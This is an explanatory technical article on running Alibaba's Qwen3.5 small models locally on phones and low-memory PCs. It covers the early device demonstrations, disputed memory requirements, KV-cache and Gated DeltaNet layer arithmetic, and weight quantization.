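# Running Qwen3.5 small models locally on phones and low-memory PCs

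## The March 2026 release and the first runs on phones and laptops

On Monday 2 March 2026, Alibaba released the four smallest language models in its Qwen3.5 family, which can run on a phone or an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. A developer showed one of them running on an iPhone the same day.

The models are named after their parameter counts. Parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers that make up a model, and "2B" means about two billion of them. The small models have 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the largest Qwen3.5 model, released on 17 February, has 397 billion parameters and takes up 807 GB. He put the 2B at 4.57 GB, or 1.27 GB in a compressed version, which is small enough to fit easily on a phone.

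### What Alibaba released and how it pitched it

Alibaba put the weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites that host models for download, under the Apache 2.0 licence, VentureBeat reported that day. The licence lets anyone use the models commercially, modify them and redistribute them without paying royalties. The last two rights matter for phones because a phone app usually needs a converted copy of the model, and people outside Alibaba make most of those copies. Alibaba also released "base" versions, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a conversational assistant, for developers who want to do that training themselves.

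All four models accept images and video as well as text. They produce text only.

The launch text, Product Hunt's *0.8B-9B native multimodal w/ more intelligence, less compute*, describes the 0.8B and 2B as "tiny and fast for edge devices", which are phones, cameras and other machines that do their computing where the user is rather than in a data centre. It says the 4B "makes a strong lightweight agent base", an agent being a program that uses a model and other software to carry out a task in several steps. It describes the 9B as "already closing the gap with much larger models", a claim about benchmark scores. CnTechPost's *Alibaba's open-source lightweight Qwen models draw Musk's attention* (2026) added that the smallest model suits real-time use on mobile devices and connected appliances. The launch text does not mention batteries; the often-repeated line that the 0.8B and 2B are meant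 for devices "where battery life is paramount" appears in VentureBeat's description.

Alibaba's Qwen team is more modest in the model cards, the documentation that accompanies each download. Its card for the 2B gives the intended uses as "prototyping, task-specific fine-tuning, and other research or development purposes". Fine-tuning means further training on examples of one particular job. The same sentence appears in the card for the 0.8B but not the 4B. So Qwen's own documentation presents the two models that the launch text recommends for phones more as models for developers to build on than as finished assistants. The cards list software that people mostly run on servers and workstations, and Qwen recommends reaching the model over a network interface. The cards contain no instructions for an iPhone, which left that work to app makers.

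The cards also give different defaults for thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. It is on for the 4B and off for the 0.8B and 2B. Qwen warns that the two smallest models are more prone than the other models to "thinking loops", in which the reasoning never ends, and advises developers to display the output as it is generated so that they can interrupt it. On a phone, such a loop would keep using the battery until someone stopped it.

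The launch got wide attention, partly because Elon Musk replied on X praising the models' "impressive intelligence density". It also came at a bad time for the team, as lead researcher Junyang Lin announced his resignation on 4 March, Beijing time, and several colleagues left with him. Willison hoped that Qwen3.5 would not be the team's last release, and a later model, Qwen 3.8 27B, did follow. By November 2026, the sidebar of *Locally AI* (Willison, 2025) linked to his newer article about running that model on his laptop.

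### What it means to run a model locally

Running a model locally requires a network connection only for the initial download. A typical phone app does not include the models, so after installing it, the user picks a model size and downloads a file of one to several gigabytes.

When the user opens a chat, the runtime, which is the software that loads the model and computes its answers, copies the weights from storage into working memory. Memory is much faster to read than storage, but devices have much less of it. A phone with 256 GB of storage may have 8 GB of memory, and the operating system and other apps need part of that. On iPhones and recent Macs, the processor and graphics chip share the same memory, called unified memory. A PC with a separate graphics card has both system memory and the card's own graphics memory (VRAM), so a statement that a model "needs 8 GB" is unclear unless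 it specifies which kind.

The runtime first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Each token is usually a word or part of one, and Qwen3.5's vocabulary has room for 248,320 of them. The model then generates its reply in two phases.

The model first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. Every prompt token is available in advance, so the runtime can put many of them through the model together. The user sees no output during prefill, which takes longer when the prompt contains a long document.

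In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the model scores every entry in its vocabulary. The runtime then picks randomly among the highest-scoring entries, favoring those with higher scores, and adds its pick to the text. Qwen recommends limiting the choice to the top 20. These steps repeat with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a limit set by the app.

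A model's context is all the tokens it can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the answer. The small Qwen3.5 models allow a context of 262,144 tokens, or almost 200,000 English words at the usual rough rate of three-quarters of a word per token. A phone's memory limits how much of that context it can use, and Qwen tells users who run out of memory to reduce the context.

A cloud service goes through the same two phases, but in a data centre. When the model runs on the phone, the prompt never leaves the device, there is no fee per token, and the model works without an internet connection.

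The first reports refer to quantization, which means storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, with some loss of accuracy.

### Two iPhones

Adrien Grondin posted the first widely shared phone demonstration on X on 2 March. Grondin develops Locally AI, an app that runs models locally on iPhones and iPads with MLX, Apple's library for machine learning on its own chips. Grondin wrote in the post that the clip showed "the 2B 6-bit model" running with MLX on an iPhone 17 Pro. Rocky (2026) reproduced the post a day later in *Qwen3.5 Small Model Series Unveiled!*.

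The details changed as other people shared the clip. On 3 March an X account called Hugging Models repeated the same points in the same order and almost the same words, again naming the iPhone 17 Pro and the 2B model at 6 bits. Neowin's *You can now run local AI models on your phone* embedded that post but labelled a screenshot credited to the same account as a model "running on Android".

Lifeboat Foundation's *Alibaba's Qwen 3* gave the same details and added in a caption that the phone was "in airplane mode". Neither Grondin nor Hugging Models mentioned airplane mode, so that detail rests on the caption. It is plausible, since the app needs no network once it has the model file. TechEBlog called the device an "iPhone 17", omitting "Pro". The iPhone 17 has 8 GB of memory and the Pro has 12 GB, so readers would wrongly think that somebody had shown the model working in 8 GB.

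These four reports most likely describe the same demonstration by Grondin, who also had an app to promote. Launching Qwen3.5 in Locally AI on Product Hunt, Grondin repeated the claim that the models beat others four times their size. That claim is about benchmark results, which a clip of a phone can't demonstrate. According to the launch notice, Locally AI offered the 0.8B, 2B and 4B models for phones but restricted the 9B to "supported iPads".

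On 3 March, a user of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware, described a separate test of the larger 4B model on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The user ran it in PocketPal, an app for running models offline. According to AI Productivity's *Qwen 3.5 4B Runs on iPhone 17 Pro Max via PocketPal* (2026), the user asked questions to test factual knowledge and multi-step reasoning, and found the answers better than the model's size would suggest. Other iPhone owners in the thread broadly agreed. The article doesn't give the number format or speed. The model was almost certainly quantized, because its weights take about 8 GB at 16 bits each, and a single app can't use most of the memory on a 12 GB iPhone.

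Both well-known demonstrations thus used the most expensive phones Apple sold at the time. There is less evidence from older phones. A Product Hunt user called the 2B's handling of images on an iPhone 16 Pro "astonishing". In a test summarised by Geeky Gadgets, Better Stack used the 0.8B and the 2B to summarise text, recognise objects and write simple code on an iPhone 14 Pro, a 2022 phone with 6 GB of memory. It ran into infinite loops, particularly with the 2B, which fits Qwen's own warning. LocalGuy's *Qwen 3.5 Small Models Released* relays a forum user's report of running the 0.8B on a seven-year-old Samsung S10e through the runtime llama.cpp.

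### A MacBook Air and a browser tab

The first report of the models running on a laptop came from Karan Kendre, a developer at Kargul Studio, who wrote that they could run "locally on my M1 MacBook Air for free". The remark, as quoted by VentureBeat, does not include the model size or the laptop's memory, and Apple sold that machine with either 8 or 16 GB. In an article a day later, Rocky wrote that the 4B model ran "smoothly" on an M1 MacBook Air and in web browsers. Kendre's remark does not support the claim about the MacBook Air.

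The second half is doubtful too, because the browser demonstration of 2 March used the 0.8B. According to a separate article from AI Productivity, the web page loads the weights into the browser, and Transformers.js, a JavaScript library from Hugging Face, runs the model on the computer's own graphics chip, without any computation on a server. It reaches the chip through WebGPU, an interface that lets web pages use graphics hardware. AI Productivity says the demonstration used the smallest model because a browser session can use only limited memory, and cautions that WebGPU support is patchier on phones than on desktops. Xenova, a Hugging Face developer, said the series could even analyse video in a browser.

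Willison tried the 9B, 4B and 2B models and found them "notably effective considering their tiny sizes", though he wrote that he had not yet spent enough time with the Qwen3.5 family. His account is more useful than most of the others because he is a named, experienced user with nothing to sell here.

### Where the 8 GB figure came from

Within weeks of the release, readers could find the figure "8 GB" given for almost any of the four models. Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose byline credits the language model Claude Opus 4.6, took its figure from another site, Awesome Agents. Codersera and MindStudio published guides. So did an author on DEV Community, who also promotes Off Grid there as a way to run the models on a phone. Digital Applied covered the release for businesses. The remaining source is apid42's *Qwen3.5 4B MXFP4*, the page for a quantized copy of the 4B model.

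| Who gave the figure | Model | What the 8 GB refers to | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Herald | 4B | Graphics memory on a PC's card | Hardware list from Awesome Agents |
| Codersera | 0.8B | System memory of a PC | List of minimum specifications |
| Digital Applied | 9B | Memory of the device, as a minimum | Summary of the release |
| MindStudio | 4B | Memory of an iPhone 15 Pro | Reasoning from a file of about 3 GB |
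| DEV Community | 4B | Memory of an Android phone, as a minimum | Guide to choosing a download |
| apid42 | 4B | Memory of an M1 MacBook Air | Compatibility table, with about 3 GB in use |

Each of these figures comes from a requirement or a recommendation, not from a report of someone running the model. Machine Herald's figures of 1.6, 4, 8 and 18 GB for the four sizes appear to be calculated at exactly 2 GB per billion parameters, the space that weights take up at 16 bits each. They leave no memory for the context and have little to do with phones, where people run quantized copies. Neowin gives 5 GB of graphics memory as the minimum for the 9B, against Machine Herald's 18 GB, but both could be right if Neowin meant a 4-bit copy. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5 9B, 4B, 2B & 0.8B*, considered the unquantized models and placed all four within reach of consumer hardware, a category that includes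 graphics cards with much more than 8 GB.

Some of these pages contain basic errors and deserve little trust on any point. Digital Applied lists models with 1.5, 3 and 5 billion parameters, none of which Alibaba released in this series. MindStudio lists an 8-billion-parameter model, which isn't in the series either, and gives a context length of 32,768 tokens, while Qwen's model cards give 262,144.

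An attempt to run the 2B model on a Pixel 8a, a phone with 8 GB of memory, failed. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 2B*, the page for a version of the model converted for phones, reports that the phone's graphics chip supported every operation in the model, but the phone ran out of memory while the runtime was still setting up. The developer blames the conversion, which expands the weights to 32 bits on the graphics chip, so the 1.97 GB file takes up several times as much memory. A second attempt, on the main processor, stopped for lack of free storage. The memory failure comes from one unfinished conversion and does not prove that the 2B cannot work in 8 GB. Better Stack's run on an iPhone 14 Pro suggests that it can. Still, the failure shows that a small file is weak evidence that a model will fit in memory.

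In these early reports, the claim that these models work offline in 8 GB of memory was therefore mostly a prediction, usually about the 4B model.

### What a short clip cannot show

A clip like Grondin's is good evidence that this model, in this format, runs on this phone. For daily use, a buyer or developer would also want to know whether it stays fast. Phones have no fan and slow their chips down when they get hot, so the first half-minute of an answer may be the fastest. A clip can also leave out the wait before the answer starts. On an iPhone, the converted 2B on Hugging Face takes about a minute to load on the graphics chip at first launch. A long prompt also adds a delay that a one-line question does not, because the model has to process the prompt before any text appears (prefill).

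The battery indicator is too coarse to show the drain from a short run. Even if constant use emptied a phone in three hours, the indicator would take 108 seconds to fall by one point. VentureBeat wrote that the two smallest models could summarise video offline "without taxing battery life", while Neowin wrote that running a model on a phone "will absolutely chew through your battery life". Neither gave a measurement. A Product Hunt user asked Grondin about battery drain and overheating in long sessions, but the thread shows no reply.

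Measuring an error rate takes many questions, each asked more than once because the runtime picks tokens partly by chance and can answer differently on a second attempt. If a user gets eight good answers to ten questions, the true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). With 400 questions and the same share of good answers, the range narrows to about four points either side of 80%. The PocketPal user and the other iPhone owners in the thread who agreed based their good impressions on questions they chose themselves and did not score.

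## How the models hold long text in little memory

A model running on a phone needs memory for its weights, which stay the same size, and for the information it stores about the text so far. In most language models, this stored information grows with every token, and in a long chat it can take more memory than the weights. Three-quarters of the layers in a Qwen3.5 model avoid this growth by each summarising the earlier text in tables of numbers that take up the same space after ten tokens as after 200,000.

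### Two kinds of layer

A language model is a stack of layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers (2,560 in the 4B model, 1,024 in the 0.8B), and each layer adjusts the list and passes it on. A layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens, then runs each token separately through a feed-forward network.

Qwen3.5 does the mixing in two ways. A full-attention layer compares the current token with every earlier one, so the runtime must store data for all of them. A Gated DeltaNet layer uses only its tables. Qwen's card for the 4B lists three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer, repeated eight times for 32 layers. The 0.8B repeats this pattern six times, for 24 layers. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on speeding up prefill, gives 24 layers for the 2B, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives 32 for the 9B. So the 0.8B and 2B have six full-attention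 layers each, and the 4B and 9B have eight.

The small Qwen3.5 models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all of the layers' weights, so a phone can't save work by skipping most of them. The common description of these models as "sparse mixture-of-experts" is wrong. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model works this way and uses about 17 billion parameters per token. Qwen's cards for the 0.8B and the 4B also list "Gated Delta Networks combined with sparse Mixture-of-Experts" among the Qwen3.5 highlights, but the layouts further down show one ordinary feed-forward network in every layer and no experts.

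### What the full-attention layers store

A full-attention layer computes a key, a value and a query for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. The key works as a label, the value is the content filed under that label, and the query describes what to look up. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values.

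Recomputing the old keys and values for every new token would be very slow, so the runtime keeps them in the KV cache. Its size follows from the model's layout:

cache in bytes = 2 × full-attention layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the model stores both a key and a value for each token. Each layer runs several lookups in parallel, called heads, and the head size is the length of each key or value. Several query heads can share one set of keys and values, called a KV head, and the formula uses only the number of KV heads. The 4B has 16 query heads but only 4 KV heads, so its cache is a quarter of the size it would be if each query head had its own set.

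The 4B has 8 full-attention layers, 4 KV heads and a head size of 256. With 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), it stores 2 × 8 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 32,768 bytes per token, or 32 KiB. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, a MiB is 1,024 KiB and a GiB is 1,024 MiB.) Shin (2026) also counts 16,384 numbers per token for this model in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*. The 0.8B has 6 full-attention layers and 2 KV heads, so it needs 12 KiB per token, as does the 2B.

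| Tokens in context | 0.8B and 2B | 4B | 4B if all 32 layers used full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 48 MiB | 128 MiB | 512 MiB |
| 32,768 | 384 MiB | 1 GiB | 4 GiB |
| 131,072 | 1.5 GiB | 4 GiB | 16 GiB |
| 262,144 | 3 GiB | 8 GiB | 32 GiB |

The last column is hypothetical and assumes the same heads in every layer. At 4,096 tokens, enough for a short chat, the difference is a few hundred megabytes. At 32,768 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, the difference is 3 GiB, which would determine whether the 4B could run on a phone.

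Images and video also fill the cache, since the model turns them into tokens. In the 0.8B's model card, Qwen recommends a setting for hour-long videos that corresponds to 224,000 video tokens. Their cache would take about 2.6 GiB, more than the model's 16-bit weights.

### How a Gated DeltaNet layer updates its table

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the layer that fills the other three-quarters of the stack. It also computes a key, a value and a query for each token. Instead of storing them, the layer uses the key and value to change a table, reads the table with the query, and moves on. The rule for one token is

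$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

and the output is $S_t q_t$. The symbols mean the following:

- $S_{t-1}$ is the table before token number $t$, and $S_t$ is the table after it.
- $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the token's key, value and query, each written as a column of numbers. The layer scales the key and query to length 1.
- $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the decay: the share of the old table that the layer keeps.
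- $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, is the write strength. It sets how far the new value replaces whatever the table already holds under this key.
- $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged when multiplied with it. The sign $\top$ turns a column into a row, so $v_t k_t^\top$ is a whole table made by multiplying every number in the value by every number in the key.

The layer multiplies the old table by $\alpha_t$ to shrink it, then looks up the value stored under the new key. It subtracts that value from the new one, scales the difference by $\beta_t$, and adds the result under the same key. The difference is the "delta" in the name, and the shrinking is the gate. The layer computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ for each token using weights fixed in training, so a chat changes the table but not the weights.

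Take an empty table with two rows and two columns, and set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1. Four tokens change it as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&5\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1). The table holds nothing under that key, so the whole value goes into the first column. The second token, with key (0, 1) and value (0, 5), fills the second column.

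The third token has the same key as the first, but its value is (5, 0). The lookup returns the old value (3, 1), the difference is (2, −1), and adding it turns the first column into (5, 0). The second column doesn't change. With a write strength of 0.5, the first column would have stopped halfway, at (4, 0.5). With a decay of 0.5 and full write strength, the second column would have shrunk to (0, 2.5), even though the new token's key matches only the first column.

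So far, the query (1, 0) returns (5, 0), and (0, 1) returns (0, 5), as they should. The fourth token has the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps both earlier keys, and the value (8, 4). The lookup returns 0.6 × (5, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 5) = (3, 4), which differs from the value by (5, 0). The layer adds 0.6 of that difference to the first column and 0.8 to the second. A query with the new key now returns exactly (8, 4), but the query (1, 0) returns (8, 0) instead of (5, 0), and (0, 1) returns (4, 5) instead of (0, 5). Storing the third item corrupted the first two because a two-column table has room for only two keys at right angles to each other. Yang and colleagues call this a memory collision.

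The real tables have 128 rows and 128 columns, so each can hold up to 128 values without overlap. The 4B has 32 such tables in each of its 24 Gated DeltaNet layers. That makes 12.6 million numbers, which take 48 MiB at 32 bits each or 24 MiB at 16. The 0.8B's tables take 18 MiB at 32 bits. Each layer also keeps a short history of recent inputs, which it blends with the current token before computing the key, value and query. According to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), this history doesn't grow with the text either.

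At the start of a chat, the tables take more memory than the cache. According to Shin, the 4B's cache overtakes the tables at about 768 tokens when both are stored at 16 bits. But if the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers used full attention instead, they would add 96 KiB of cache per token, so even 32-bit tables save memory after 512 tokens.

### What a fixed-size table loses

A layer that must fit 30,000 tokens into tables with 128 columns has to drop or blur most of the details. To measure the loss, Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then asked them to retrieve a single item hidden in a long text. When the item was a number in ordinary essays, the model with only Gated DeltaNet layers found it every time in texts of about 1,000 tokens and 92.2% of the time at 4,000, but only 29.6% at 8,000. When the item was a UUID, a long random identifier, the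 model found it 86.6% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 27.6% at 4,000.

Part of the collapse at 8,000 tokens may come from training on 4,000-token texts. But distance alone doesn't explain it, because the same model still succeeded 91.8% of the time at 8,000 tokens in an easier version of the test, with repetitive filler around the item. Essays give the tables far more to record, and the entries collide. The decay helps by clearing out old material. The older DeltaNet, which has the same delta rule without the decay, found the number in only 18.6% of the 4,000-token essays.

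*Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) reports an even steeper drop for smaller models, with 340 million parameters. At 1,000 tokens, the Gated DeltaNet model recalled 99.6% of hidden words, 38.4% of numbers and 0.4% of UUIDs, while the model with ordinary attention scored at least 93% on every task. The paper promotes a rival kind of layer, but the pattern agrees with the results of Gated DeltaNet's inventors. Random strings such as UUIDs are the hardest to keep because the model can't reconstruct any part of them from context. So when someone asks a phone about a long contract, the tables are more likely to have kept what a clause is about than an account number.

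The full-attention layers are there to recover such details. Zeng and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.5 9B by giving it a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asking for the word that completed one of them. When they cut the model off after successive layers, it did no better than guessing until they included the twentieth layer, which uses full attention. They then replaced the output of the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it with those layers' output from a prompt that asked about a different pair. In 99 of 100 cases, the model answered the other prompt's question. The Gated DeltaNet layers had computed which pair to look up, and the full-attention layer retrieved the answer from the cache.

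The smaller model is less able to compensate for disabled layers. When the researchers disabled those three layers in the 9B, later full-attention layers recovered the answer and accuracy stayed at 100%. Disabling the corresponding layers in the 0.8B cut accuracy to 13%. The test was short and artificial, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how either model would handle a real document.

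The model needs both kinds of layer. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each kind in turn from the base version of the 0.8B, and both times its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 35% to zero. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.6 to 625 without the 6 full-attention layers and to about 268,000 without the 18 Gated DeltaNet layers. The larger rise doesn't prove that the Gated DeltaNet layers matter more, because the researchers removed three times as many layers in that test, along with their feed-forward networks, and removing 18 layers at random did even more damage.

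### Why one layer in four

Fewer full-attention layers would shrink the cache further, so the question is how many a model needs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models with different layer types and ratios. For those with Gated DeltaNet, they report these average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Gated DeltaNet layers per full-attention layer | Recall from long text | General language tests |
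|---|---|---|
| No full attention | 0.356 | 0.487 |
| 24 | 0.341 | 0.468 |
| 12 | 0.352 | 0.478 |
| 6 | 0.425 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.478 |

An ordinary model with full attention in every layer scored 0.423 on recall. Adding only a few full-attention layers to the hybrid did not improve its recall, but with one in seven it matched the ordinary model, and going up to one in four added little. The language scores barely changed, so on their own they give no reason to include full attention. Wang and colleagues recommend a ratio between 3:1 and 6:1, which means one full-attention layer in every four to seven. On this evidence, Qwen made a cautious choice with one in four and could perhaps have made the cache smaller. However, the models tested had at most 1.3 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, and longer texts may need more full attention.

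*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also compares ratios, using a larger model with the same 3:1 pattern. It reports a saving in KV cache of up to 75%, which is what one full-attention layer in four should give. The model's other layers are a close relative of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what to forget. A ratio of 3:1 gave the best predictions on text outside the training data, but by tiny margins. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) quotes the perplexities as 5.65 at 3:1, 5.66 at 1:1, 5.70 at 7:1 and 5.77 with full attention throughout.

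Five months after releasing the small models, Alibaba published *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026), for which it trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model based on the Qwen3.5 design. The version with the 3:1 pattern averaged 53.81% across nine benchmarks, against 49.87% for the version with full attention in every layer. A third version, which kept one full-attention layer in four but limited the others to the latest 128 tokens, averaged 51.15%. This suggests that the tables do something useful that a short window of recent text can't. The benchmarks cover knowledge, maths, reasoning and code, but not recall from a long document, so the comparison doesn't test the team's claim that full attention is particularly important for long texts.

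*Kimi Linear* reports the most relevant test on long text. It compares a 3:1 Gated DeltaNet hybrid with a full-attention model, each with 48 billion parameters and trained in the same way. Across a set of benchmarks at a context of 128,000 tokens, the hybrid averaged 51.2 and the full-attention model 52.2. That is a small loss for a cache a quarter of the size. It is uncertain whether the loss would stay that small in a model with 2 or 4 billion parameters. The long-context scores of the small Qwen3.5 models depend on their size and training as well as on this design.

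Theory also supports mixing the layers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a task that combines retrieving an item with working out whether a count is odd or even. Under certain assumptions about numerical precision, a Qwen-style hybrid can solve it in a fixed number of reasoning steps, while a model with only full attention needs more steps as the input grows. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers fails if its tables are too small for the input, however long it reasons. The result doesn't establish which ratio of layers is best.

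### The 128K-context advice and an 8 GB device

Qwen advises reducing the context when memory runs out, but the 4B's model card recommends keeping "at least 128K tokens to preserve thinking capabilities". At 32 KiB per token, a 16-bit cache holding 131,072 tokens takes 4 GiB. The weights take at least another 2 GB, even at 4 bits each. On an 8 GB phone, that leaves less than 2 GB for the operating system, the runtime and every other app, so keeping the recommended context with a 16-bit cache is unrealistic.

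The advice to use a 128K context makes more sense for servers. It concerns thinking mode, because the reasoning takes up context like any other text. Qwen's code examples for the 4B allow up to 81,920 tokens of output with thinking on, which would add 2.5 GiB to the cache, and 32,768 with it off, which would add 1 GiB. The 0.8B's card doesn't include this advice, and that model would need only 1.5 GiB for a 128K context.

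A very short context is a problem for thinking mode, however. Shin ran the 4B in thinking mode on 200 grade-school maths problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and it reached that limit on 48.5% of them. An app that restricts the context to 4,096 tokens to save memory would therefore often cut the model off before it finished reasoning, even on simple problems. This is good evidence that thinking needs more than 4,096 tokens, but not that it needs 128,000. Qwen doesn't say how much worse the answers get between those two sizes.

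Qwen recommends leaving the reasoning from earlier replies out of the context in longer conversations. This should free memory, since a runtime can delete those tokens from the KV cache, but it can't delete them from the Gated DeltaNet tables, where every token has blended with the rest. To remove old reasoning completely, the runtime has to restore a copy of the tables saved before the reasoning began and process the final answer again.

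Another option is to store the cache in fewer bits. At 4 bits per number, the 4B's cache for 131,072 tokens would shrink from 4 GiB to slightly over 1 GiB. In Shin's tests, the model solved 59.5% of the maths problems with the 4-bit cache, against 60.0% with the 16-bit cache, and still found every hidden item in texts of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. These tests simulated the rounding on full-size numbers, so they measured accuracy but not the memory saved on a device. They also used texts much shorter than 128,000 tokens.

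The tables are much more sensitive. Storing them at 8 bits cut the maths score from 60.0% to 34.5%. The runtime rewrites the tables for every token, and each rewrite can add a new rounding error to the old ones, whereas it writes a key to the cache only once, so that key's error stays the same. When Shin carried the rounding error over to the next step instead of discarding it, the score returned to 60.0%. There is little reason to compress the tables on a phone, because they take up only 24 to 48 MiB in the 4B. On an 8 GB device, turning thinking off and keeping the context at or below 32,768 tokens holds the cache to 1 GiB without compressing anything.

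## Storing the weights in fewer bits (quantization)

In a short chat, the weights take up most of the memory a model needs. Qwen publishes them at 16 bits each, and at that size the 4B model's weights alone would fill the memory of an 8 GB phone. Quantized copies usually use 4 to 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the 4B model loses little accuracy on most tests, but the 0.8B can lose much more. Below 4 bits, the losses grow quickly, and long reasoning is the first ability to fail.

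### Rounding one group of weights

A quantizer, the program that makes the smaller file, splits the weights into groups and rounds each group separately. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right on Q*, write the rule for one weight $w$ as

$$c = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}(w/s) + z,\ 0,\ 2^N - 1\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,(c - z)$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits, $c$ is the whole-number code stored in the file, and $\hat{w}$ is the weight the runtime recovers. The scale $s$ is the gap between neighbouring values that the codes can represent, and the zero point $z$ is the code that stands for zero. Clamping replaces a code outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed one.

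A group of eight weights might run from −0.42 to 0.33, a range of 0.75. Four bits allow 16 codes with 15 steps between them, so the scale is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05. Dividing 0.42 by 0.05 gives 8.4, which rounds to a zero point of 8. For the weight −0.17, the quantizer computes −0.17 ÷ 0.05 = −3.4, rounds it to −3, adds 8 and stores the code 5. To restore the weight, the runtime computes 0.05 × (5 − 8) = −0.15, which is off by 0.02.

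| Original weight | −0.42 | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit code | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Restored from 4 bits | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Error at 4 bits | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2-bit code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Restored from 2 bits | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

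At 4 bits, no weight is off by more than 0.02, although 0.03 and 0.05 now get the same code. At 2 bits there are only four codes, so the scale grows to 0.25 and four different weights become zero.

One unusually large weight causes the same kind of error. If the last weight were 3.33 instead of 0.33, the range would be 3.75 and the 4-bit scale would be 0.25, so the other seven weights would round to the same values as they do at 2 bits. Small groups limit the error because an outlier affects only the weights that share its scale.

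The runtime normally restores the weights a few at a time during the calculation, so it never holds a full-size copy in memory. The conversion that ran out of memory on the Pixel 8a was an exception.

### Why "4-bit" files average more than 4 bits

Every group needs its own scale, and usually its own zero point or offset, so a file contains more than the codes:

average bits per weight = bits per code + (bits for the scale and zero point ÷ weights in the group)

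A plain 4-bit conversion with Apple's MLX library, such as *Qwen3.5 9B 4bit*, uses groups of 64 weights. MLX keeps a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each group, which adds 32 ÷ 64 = 0.5 bits per weight, for a total of 4.5. An MLX 6-bit file with the same group size averages 6.5 bits per weight, and Grondin's iPhone demonstration probably used such a file. Mirai Labs' *Mirai's Qwen3.5-9B Medium Quantization* (2026) uses groups of 32 with a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point, for an average of 4.625 bits per weight.

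A file's size in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by 8. The table gives the results in GB, with the sizes of some real files in brackets.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1.6 (1.56) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 (0.6) |
| 2B | 4 (4.57) | 2 (1.97) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4B | 8 (9.0) | 4 (4.6) | 3 (3.6) | 2 (2.8) |
| 9B | 18 | 9 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

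The real sizes for the 0.8B come from ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF* for the 16-bit version and mlx-optiq's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-OptiQ-4bit* for the 4-bit version. Willison gave the 4.57 GB figure for the 2B, and the 1.97 GB file is for Google's LiteRT-LM runtime. The sizes for the 4B come from Hob-forge's *Qwen3.5-4B-Instruct-GGUF*. Its publisher makes quantized models for small graphics cards and lists file sizes in GiB (1 GiB is 1.07 GB).

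The formula works well at 16 and 8 bits but underestimates file size at 4. Hob-forge's 4-bit file for the 4B model is almost 40% larger than the formula gives. Its size relative to the 8-bit file implies an average of 5.1 bits per weight. At the same rate, the 9B model would take about 5.8 GB instead of 4.5.

### The vocabulary takes up a third of the 0.8B

Part of the gap comes from the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each of the 248,320 entries in Qwen3.5's vocabulary. The model looks up a token's row when it reads the token. According to its model card, the 2B model also uses this table at the end, comparing its result with every row to score the possible next tokens.

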